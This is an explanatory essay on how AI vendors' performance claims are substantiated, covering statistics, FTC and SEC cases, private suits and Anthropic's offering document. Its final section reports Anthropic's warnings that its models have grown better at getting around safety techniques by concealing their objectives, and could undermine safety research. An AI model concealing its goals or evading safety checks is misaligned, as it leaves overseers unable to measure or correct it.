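Suppose the tasks, settings and scoring are all sound, and a product succeeds on 180 of 200 tasks. Its score is 90%, but another 200 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests, is roughly 85% to 93%. The company could fairly say that its product succeeded on 90% of the tasks in its test, but not that it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

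Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tasks. With 720 successes in 800, the interval would still be about 88% to 92%. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a model's two-point lead in a public ranking is due to chance.

Luck is a larger problem when developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each on a different set of 200 tasks. The best score will typically be about 93%. If the developer submits only that version to a public leaderboard, the score will be accurately reported but higher than the version's true success rate. The developer could correct for this by testing the chosen version on fresh tasks and publishing the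 new result, whatever it is. Selective reporting can also be a legal problem, as the POM Wonderful case showed. Workado's order requires the company to keep tests that contradict its claims as well as those that support them.

A company needs a large test to support a claim that failures are very rare. If a product's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If a start-up's summaries included every drug allergy in 50 hospital records, that result would still be consistent with a product that misses an allergy in about 6% of records.

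### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Systems like this can "hallucinate", meaning they state things that are false or have no basis in the record. Pieces advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure.

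In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces. At least four major hospitals in the state had been giving the company patient data for its summaries. Paxton's office said its investigation found that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. No court ruled on the question. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, Healthcare Dive reported.

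By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. If reviewers found one such error, it would need about 470,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries. But a summary counts as evidence only once someone has compared it with the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 comparisons would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Software could do some of the checking, but the company would then need to know how many severe errors the software missed.

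The rate also depends on how reviewers define "severe". The same summaries will have a much lower rate if reviewers count only errors that could kill a patient than if they also count errors that could delay treatment. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) covers Pieces' reply to the state on this point. The company said that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under a classification of errors by severity, that no industry-wide classification existed, and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public.

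The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a form of settlement in which a company makes promises to the state. Pieces promised to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on the products. It paid no penalty. The assurance lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one if the company asks. To interpret the advertised rate, a hospital would have needed to know at least how many summaries reviewers had checked and what they had counted as severe.

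### Why users' impressions are weak evidence

Many sellers promise that AI will save time, and the easiest way to support that promise is to ask users how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable those answers are. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.

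Before the trial, the 16 programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. A survey of the programmers would have led to advertising that claimed a time saving, which the trial contradicted.

Earlier experiments found large speedups, including one in which programmers with AI were 56% faster. But Becker and colleagues point out that that experiment's task was to build a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming work and probably resembles material in the model's training data. Other studies counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code.

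The range around the 2025 trial's 19% figure ran from 2% to 39%, and the trial covered only experts working on large projects they knew well. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more reliable lesson than "AI slows down developers". Both statements describe the same data, but "AI slows down developers" can easily be read as applying to programmers and tools that the trial never covered.

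Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, and METR called the data unreliable. By then some programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025, but said its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

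People's own estimates have meanwhile become far more optimistic. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) treats surveys as a useful but flawed complement to other evidence, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions. A company with a similar survey could say that its users report working three times as fast, as long as the rest of the advertisement doesn't turn that report into a promise. To claim that the product makes people three times as fast, the company would probably need a controlled comparison.

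### When the product changes after the test

METR's first trial tested AI tools from the first half of 2025, so anyone who cited it in 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down would have been relying on results from older tools. Evidence about a commercial product can go out of date even faster, because the seller may replace the model with a newer or cheaper one, or change the model's instructions, without changing the product's name or advertisements. If the seller rents the model from another company, that company may make the change.

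An update that improves a product overall can still make it worse at the advertised task. Suppose the maker of the record summariser switches to a model that writes clearer, shorter summaries but sometimes leaves out an allergy. The earlier tests were done on a version that hospitals can no longer buy. Test results can also become outdated when the product stays the same but the conditions in which it is used change. A detector trained on text from one version of ChatGPT may do worse as people start using programs that write differently.

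The order against Workado requires the company to have evidence for a claim when it first makes it and each time it repeats it. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and "timeliness". The order binds only Workado, but the general rule also requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a claim when it makes it. A company that keeps running an old advertisement after its product has changed is therefore probably taking a risk.

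A small change to a product does not always require a new study. The Pfizer opinion did not rule out relying on valid tests of a similar product, so a company might keep using its old results if it can show that the new version performs at least as well. The best way to check is to run both versions on the same tasks. If the versions take different sets of 200 tasks and the score falls from 180 to 170, the drop could easily be luck. But suppose they take the same 200 tasks, and the new version fails 12 that the old one passed and passes only two that the old one failed. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the company should suspect that the update did some harm.

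A company can also put the version and date in the claim, as in "version 2.1 found every drug allergy in 50 records in March 2026." That claim will remain true after an update, but it could still mislead a hospital that is buying version 3 and reasonably assumes the result applies to that version.

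## What the Federal Trade Commission has charged and ordered

In September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". Three were against sellers of supposed money-making businesses, and the last was against Rytr, a writing assistant that could draft customer reviews. The FTC kept bringing cases about AI claims after a new president took office in January 2025, but later withdrew its order against Rytr. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026.

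Most of the companies accused of overstating their technology settled before trial, so the public account of their products rests largely on allegations that no court has tested.

### Products that did not do what the advertisements described

In 2023 Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company based in Georgia, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox said on its website that phones and other smart devices overheard people's conversations, and that AI could identify people who were about to buy something. A plumber could supposedly get a weekly list of local people who had talked about needing one. Cox acknowledged that the service was creepy but said it was definitely great for marketing.

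According to the FTC's complaint, the service used no voice data. Cox resold lists of email addresses from data brokers at a significant markup, and only a fraction of the people listed lived near the customer's business. When customers doubted the pitch, Cox allegedly coached its staff to mention Alexa, Google and Samsung as examples of its 570 data sources.

Cox also told customers that people had opted in to being listened to by accepting the terms of service on their apps and devices. The FTC alleged that this was also false, and that collecting voice data with such weak consent would itself have broken the law if the service had worked as advertised.

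DoNotPay sold a working chatbot for $36 every two months. It called the product "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could draft "ironclad" letters and sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as comparing the product favourably with human lawyers. The FTC traced the quotation to a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper ran for young people.

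According to the complaint, when an assault victim chose DoNotPay's "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident and invited questions, but gave the same irrelevant reply to whatever the victim typed. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay claimed that another feature could check a small company's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the feature could not do this. The company also advertised documents, including a residential lease, at times when subscribers could not generate them.

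The FTC charged these last two claims as false, and the broader claim that the service worked like a human lawyer as false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The agency therefore didn't have to establish how bad the letters were. It could instead point out that the company's staff had never tested the quality of most of the legal features, that the company had hired no lawyers to do so, and that none of its technology had been trained on a full and current body of American law.

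Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, supported the case but wanted it interpreted narrowly. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he wrote that the agency was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry, and that Congress had given it no power to regulate AI as such. He also doubted that the public would gain from action against a company that gave accurate legal advice by computer, or one that offered a lesser service and advertised it honestly.

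### Real products with unsupported performance claims

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes walk-through scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC said more than 800 schools had them. It alleged that Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

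In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people without weapons set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would have to check about 500 of them every morning. Raising a scanner's sensitivity usually makes it miss fewer knives but causes more false alarms, so a school needs to know both the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

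The FTC brought a second charge about Evolv's evidence. Evolv had promoted a report from a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". Ferguson's concurring statement (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings. NBC Chicago reported that the company had released a 25-page version of the results and withheld a 52-page version, in which the scanner detected only 58% of knives. Someone released the longer version by mistake in answer to a records request.

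IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers, who built it into products such as home security systems. The company claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on "millions of faces". It told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC checked these claims partly against public tests of algorithms that IntelliVision had submitted to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the algorithms ranked outside the top 100 on one standard measure, how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person.

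The FTC alleged that the "millions of faces" came from about 100,000 people, and that IntelliVision had used software to make several variants of each image. Variants can help a system cope with changes in a picture, but they don't add new people.

The word "bias" was harder to define. In a separate statement, Ferguson (2024) said that equal error rates across groups are only one possible definition of an unbiased system, and that he was not voting to make it the official one. Other definitions might depend on the developer's intentions or how carefully it tried to avoid disparities in training. IntelliVision hadn't said which definition it meant, so it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. A developer can reduce this burden by naming the measure it used.

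The software company accessiBe sold a plug-in that was supposed to make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, technical standards for making sites usable by people with disabilities. In one advertisement, which the law firm Fredrikson quotes from the complaint, accessiBe promised compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". The FTC alleged that the plug-in had failed to fix basic components such as menus, headings and tables on some sites. In announcing the case, the FTC also alleged that accessiBe had arranged for articles on other websites to look like impartial reviews, without disclosing its connections to the reviewers.

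### Promised earnings

The three remaining cases in Operation AI Comply were a much older kind of case. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* quotes FTC staff calling them "oldies but not-so-goodies". Ascend Ecom, for example, sold people online stores and told them that its AI tools would help them earn a steady income. The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more.

The agency has since brought more cases over earnings claims, against Click Profit, Air AI and Growth Cave. It sued Click Profit in March 2025, alleging that buyers paid tens of thousands of dollars for online stores that were supposed to earn passive income with the help of AI, and that many of the stores earned little or nothing. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold small businesses software that holds sales conversations, along with coaching and the right to resell the software. The agency alleged that Air AI made false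 promises about earnings and refunds, and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

An earnings claim needs different evidence from a claim about technology. A shop owner could use software that picks products very well and still lose money after fees, stock and advertising. The seller therefore needs records of what its customers have earned, and a good benchmark score can't replace them. This also makes such cases easier for the FTC, which can compare the promised income with the real income without examining the software.

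### What the companies paid and agreed to

The settlements over technology were mostly small, and two of the companies below paid nothing.

| Company | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | Needs evidence for any claim about how well its professional services perform; had to notify people who subscribed from 2021 to 2023 |
| Evolv | None | Needs evidence for claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labour costs; had to let some schools cancel their contracts |
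| IntelliVision | None | Needs competent and reliable testing for claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to being fooled by photographs |
| accessiBe | $1 million | Needs evidence before claiming that its automated products make any website compliant; may not pass off reviews as independent |
| Cox and two suppliers | $880,000 from Cox, $25,000 from each supplier | May not misrepresent their marketing services, including the use of voice data, consumers' consent and local targeting |

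One reason for the low figures is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. For years the FTC had obtained refunds for customers by going straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The Court unanimously held that this section allows only injunctions, which are orders about future conduct. The FTC used Section 13(b) against Evolv, so it could not seek refunds for the schools.

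The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave schools 60 days to cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and they owed nothing for the period after cancellation. The order excluded schools that had first run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they started using them. Most of these exclusions seem to cover buyers who had already had a chance to see how the scanners performed.

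Even the right to cancel divided the Commission. Melissa Holyoak, another commissioner, supported the complaint but dissented from this remedy because she thought it amounted to undoing the contracts, which Section 13(b) does not allow. Ferguson thought it was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it stopped Evolv from collecting future fees but did not make it return past ones.

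A company can agree in a settlement to pay more than the FTC could easily win in court. DLA Piper points out that if Cox had fought, the agency would have had to win two cases in turn before it could recover anything. Earnings schemes are different because they often break specific FTC rules on selling business opportunities, and the agency can seek refunds in court for those violations. Buyers may still get little of the money, even from a large judgment, because a court may enter judgment for everything they lost and then suspend most of it if the seller can't pay.

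### Business buyers and the firms behind the seller

DLA Piper found that seven of the FTC's last eight AI-washing cases involved claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, advises companies that the same standards of deception and substantiation apply whether the buyer is a consumer or a sophisticated business.

The audience for a claim can affect how the FTC reads it. A manufacturer of security systems may read IntelliVision's claim of "one of the highest accuracy rates" more critically than a homeowner would. IntelliVision's customers could also have looked up its results on NIST's website. The FTC charged the company anyway, which suggests that a seller can't defend a false claim by arguing that an expert buyer should have checked it. Cox's customers had less information with which to check its claims. Some asked hard questions, and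 the company allegedly answered with more false statements.

The FTC has also charged firms that supplied the seller. Cox got Active Listening from a company called MindSift, which let Cox sell the service under Cox's own brand. MindSift and another small firm, 1010 Digital Works, allegedly gave Cox marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions that misled small businesses about the service. The FTC charged both firms with deception and with providing the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Under this doctrine, a firm itself breaks Section 5 if it gives someone else the means to mislead the public.

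This could matter for AI well beyond marketing agencies. Many companies build products on a model they rent from its developer, and some repeat the developer's claims about it. If a developer gave its business customers a brochure with an invented accuracy figure, the FTC could charge the developer along with any customer that passed the figure on. The Commission voted 2–0 in August 2026 to make the suppliers' orders final, along with Cox's. Three of its five seats were vacant, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

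### Rytr and the limits of deception

The FTC objected to how subscribers might use Rytr's feature for writing testimonials and reviews, but did not accuse Rytr of lying to them. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint alleged that the feature produced genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. In the FTC's view, the feature's only likely use was to help people post fake reviews that would deceive shoppers.

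The Commission charged Rytr with supplying the means to deceive and with an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the Commission approved an order that banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented.

A year later, with Ferguson in the chair, the Commission set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the complaint had never described a violation of the law. It lists three situations in which courts or the Commission have accepted a charge of supplying the means to deceive:

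- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The Commission found that Rytr fitted none of them. The company had written no deceptive advertisements, and its tool had at least one honest use, drafting a review for a customer to edit. According to the records, some users had generated reviews in huge numbers, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any fraud. The unfairness charge also failed, because the complaint did not show that substantial injury to consumers was likely and did not consider the benefits of a new writing tool. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would also be liable.

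The comparison with pencils seems too generous to Rytr. The 2024 majority was judging a feature made just for writing reviews, whose honest uses were far narrower than those of a general writing tool. An honest customer has little use for ten thousand reviews. But the Commission's argument about the missing evidence was stronger. If its staff had traced some of these reviews to shopping websites and shown that Rytr knew about them, the case would have fitted the third situation on the list. Without that, the FTC had shown only that the tool could be misused and that some subscribers had behaved suspiciously.

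In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to direct the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Setting aside the Rytr order was the agency's first step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The Commission wrote that companies should still answer for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do, and cited the DoNotPay order as an example. Five months later, it charged Cox's suppliers with this kind of deception.

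The FTC currently treats an AI product's capacity for harm separately from what the company says about it. A developer is not liable for deception merely because its model could help fraudsters write convincing emails. It could still be liable if it knew that a particular customer was using the model for fraud, or if it falsely advertised that the model would refuse to help.

### How far the cases go

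The cases can be sorted roughly by the FTC's main objection. This count covers thirteen: the five in Operation AI Comply and those against Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado, Click Profit, Air AI, Growth Cave and Cox. Six were mainly about promised earnings. Five were about how well a real system performed: DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe and Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector. Rytr's case concerned misuse. Cox's case looks more like the earnings cases than the performance cases, since the FTC alleged that Cox's AI was really a mailing list. On that view, seven of the thirteen were ordinary fraud with an AI label.

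These proportions depend on what counts as an AI case. Fleischaker reports more than a dozen cases in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's count of thirteen since 2024 unless she is using a broader definition. The groups also overlap, because DoNotPay advertised some features that did not exist and others that existed but worked badly.

None of the thirteen companies is a leading developer of general-purpose AI models. DoNotPay's service was connected to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the FTC's complaint was about DoNotPay's claims for its own product. One reason may be that small sellers make cruder claims, which are easier to disprove. The FTC opened an investigation of AI developers in 2026, though this does not amount to charging them.

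The orders also specify little about how much evidence an AI claim needs. The DoNotPay and Evolv orders define competent and reliable evidence identically, closely following the FTC's usual definition of scientific evidence. The evidence must be sufficient "in quality and quantity" by the standards of the relevant field. Neither order specifies how many legal letters DoNotPay would have to test or how many knives Evolv would have to test its scanners with. IntelliVision's order is a little stricter because it specifically requires testing.

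The FTC has hardly had to decide how much evidence a claim about AI needs, because the claims it challenged were so extreme. The FTC alleged that Evolv promised to detect all weapons, which a single missed knife would disprove, that accessiBe promised to make any website accessible, and that IntelliVision claimed to have no bias. DoNotPay had barely tested its legal features, so the FTC didn't need to decide how much testing would have been enough. A harder case would involve a company that had run a decent test that its critics thought was too small.

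Workado's order comes closest to dealing with that kind of dispute, since it lists the records the company must keep about its tests and data, but it binds only Workado. A clearer standard would probably emerge only if a company fought its case through the courts, as POM Wonderful did over its claims about pomegranate juice.

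## Claims made to investors

The software firm that tells employers its tool picks the best applicant 95% of the time may also repeat that figure to investors when it wants to sell shares. These investors may never use the tool, but they want to know whether the company will make money, and the tool's accuracy is one reason to think it will.

The main American rule against misleading investors is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Part (b) forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths in connection with buying or selling shares. It covers start-ups that raise money privately as well as companies on a stock exchange. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, given everything else investors know. A false claim about a minor feature might therefore deceive customers who wanted that feature without being material to investors.

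Fraud under this rule also requires intent to deceive or recklessness, which the FTC doesn't have to prove in an advertising case. The statement must also be false or misleading. If the firm never measured its 95% figure but the figure turns out to be right, it has broken advertising law but probably hasn't defrauded its investors, unless it led them to think it had run tests.

A company that offers shares to the public faces a stricter law. It must file a registration statement with the SEC, and most of that statement becomes the prospectus that buyers receive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it should have included. They don't need to prove that anyone meant to mislead them, and usually don't need to have read the statement. Directors and the banks that sell the shares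 can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

| | Advertising law (Section 5) | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Customers | People who buy or sell the company's shares | Buyers of shares sold under the registration statement |
| State of mind | Irrelevant | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company |
| Silence | Deceptive if the circumstances imply a claim | Unlawful if it makes a statement misleading | Also unlawful if it leaves out a material fact that SEC rules require |
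| Who can bring a case | The FTC | The SEC, investors and, for wilful violations, prosecutors | Investors |

### Forecasts and silence

Companies have to talk about the future to raise money, and forecasts are often wrong. A 1995 statute, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, therefore limits private suits against public companies over forward-looking statements. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. The software firm could write that it expects to reach 95% accuracy next year, and explain that it has not yet tried the tool on senior jobs. But "our tool is 95% accurate" describes the present, so the statute doesn't protect it. An article in the Daily Journal advises companies to describe AI still in development as forward-looking,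 and to keep it separate from what they already sell. The protection does not apply to cases brought by the SEC or to initial public offerings.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether silence alone can violate Rule 10b-5(b). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, much of it high in sulphur. An international rule was about to restrict sulphur in ships' fuel, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its reports. In 2018 Macquarie revealed that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that its silence was therefore fraud.

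The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions, even when another rule required the company to disclose the information. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules directly. The FTC drew a similar distinction in *International Harvester*.

Suppose a listed AI developer discovers that its model can break into hospital networks. If its reports don't mention the subject at all, shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b). But if it writes that it "tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release" and leaves out the result, they can argue that the sentence is a half-truth. Like the reasonable basis rule, the decision gives a cautious company some reason to avoid the subject.

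### Cases brought by the government

The SEC's first AI-washing cases concerned claims that two investment advisers made to clients. Delphia, a Toronto firm, advertised that it fed clients' personal data into AI that chose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had built no such system, and that it kept making similar claims after admitting this to the agency's examiners in 2021. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. They paid $400,000 in total (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). The SEC's advertising rule for advisers resembles the FTC's, because an adviser must reasonably believe it could substantiate a factual claim if the SEC asked.

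Presto Automation, once listed on Nasdaq, sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. According to the SEC, Presto at first failed to disclose that the technology belonged to another company, and later claimed that its own version eliminated human order-taking, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC brought charges that did not require proof of intent. Presto settled in January 2025, again without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no penalty, partly because of its cooperation and its weak finances.

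Prosecutors make a more serious accusation against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, which was supposed to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases. The indictment alleges that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that tracked the rate and told staff the data was a trade secret.

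According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), which announces a parallel civil suit, puts the figure at over $42 million. Holland & Knight (2025) reported in July that the SEC had not yet been able to serve him with its complaint, apparently because he lived in Spain. He pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the court released him on a $250,000 bond.

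Investors care a great deal whether software or people process a company's orders, because software can handle ten times as many at little extra cost, while a call centre needs roughly ten times as many people. Shoppers may not care, as long as they receive what they ordered. This probably explains why hidden human labour appears so often in cases about investors.

Kubient, an advertising technology company, claimed in the documents for its initial public offering that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had no actual data to support the comparison. Quinn Emanuel reports that the former chief executive pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

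### What private suits have achieved

Investors sue over AI claims much more often than the government does. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) uses a broader definition and counts 21 in 2025 and 87 between 2021 and March 2026. Only 37 of those 87 suits alleged AI washing, while 67 alleged that companies had misled investors about AI-driven performance, demand for AI products or their ability to sell them. A company can overestimate its sales even when its AI works, so many of these suits have little to do with what the technology can do.

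The main obstacle for most suits is an early motion to dismiss. Defendants filed one in 96% of the securities suits brought and resolved between 2016 and 2025, according to figures in Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026). To survive, investors must give specific facts suggesting that the statement was false and that the company knew it or was reckless. The 1995 statute normally prevents them from demanding the company's documents until the judge has ruled on the motion. The FTC, by contrast, can compel a company to hand over its test results before accusing it of wrongdoing.

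Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examines nine rulings on AI suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the judge dismissed at least part of the case. Investors in Tesla lost claims about its self-driving software because they had no specific facts from the time showing that the cars couldn't complete a drive without human intervention. Investors in General Motors also lost their claim over the statement that its subsidiary Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver", because they described the cars' erratic driving but did not compare it with the way people drive.

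Some claims survived. Cruise's chief executive had said its cars operated with "the human out of the loop", and the companies did not dispute that people were involved in running them. In a suit against GigaCloud, an online marketplace, employees said its "complex AI software" depended on manual calculations and 100 IT staff. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a Connecticut case that went ahead after former employees said a company's "health intelligence platform" had never existed. Without insiders like these, investors would struggle to show that a developer's private tests contradicted its public statements.

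A suit can also be harder to dismiss when the statement it challenges is technical. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) describes a suit in which the judge dismissed the challenge to a company's plain-English statements about its cars' autonomy. The judge allowed the challenge to a nearly equivalent statement, that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because that is an engineering standard the judge could not assess at such an early stage. Judges might treat disputed benchmark scores the same way.

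Few suits have produced much money. Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026), in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, found eight AI-related settlements with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The average was about $33 million, but only because one company, TuSimple, paid $189 million, more than 70% of the total. Eight settlements are too few to reliably predict what the next suit will be worth.

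AI-related suits by investors were 13% of the main group of filings in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 73% of the fall in market value that Cornerstone Research measured. Cornerstone's measure includes the whole fall in each company's shares, whatever caused it. The investors would have to prove how much of the fall came from a misleading statement.

### The SEC's review of AI companies

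On 30 October 2026, David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He said in an interview that his main concern was that companies give investors accurate information about material matters, and that where they don't, "enforcement will be present" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were then worried about heavy spending on AI and about circular deals, in which companies fund their own customers, so the review may focus more on companies' finances than on what models can do.

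The review is not a rule and creates no new duties, and the report of the interview did not name any company under examination. EconoTimes describes two earlier documents that are not rules either. In June 2024, SEC staff said that existing disclosure requirements could apply to AI, and that they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. Such a recommendation is not binding unless the Commission adopts it.

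It is also unclear how many cases will follow. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) calls this a continued decline, although the agency's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and made the statement public on 26 October. SEC staff review these documents before the shares go on sale, but they don't certify that the contents are true. Separately, the FTC has sent Anthropic demands for information.

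The risk section of Anthropic's offering document takes up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering document (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). At 250 words a minute, it would take more than four and a half hours to read.

Some of the warnings are also capability claims. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Anthropic presents this as a danger, because a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could undermine the work. But an investor could take it as evidence that the models are very good. If the models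 wrote little of the code, the statement would exaggerate what they can do. If they had already undermined important safety research, warning only that they "could" do so might be a half-truth.

The distinction between what has happened and what might happen also applies to incidents. Anthropic says that attackers have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It describes other dangers, such as autonomous systems taking harmful actions at scale, only as possibilities. Investors often sue over warnings of this second kind. Those who sued ON24, a software company, alleged that its prospectus warned of possible trouble with customers when the trouble had already begun. A developer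 that knows of a serious incident should therefore report it as something that has already happened.

Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of harm so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. These warnings are forecasts, but the 1995 statute doesn't protect forecasts in an initial public offering. *Macquarie* offers little protection either, because Section 11 expressly covers material facts that a company was required to include but left out.

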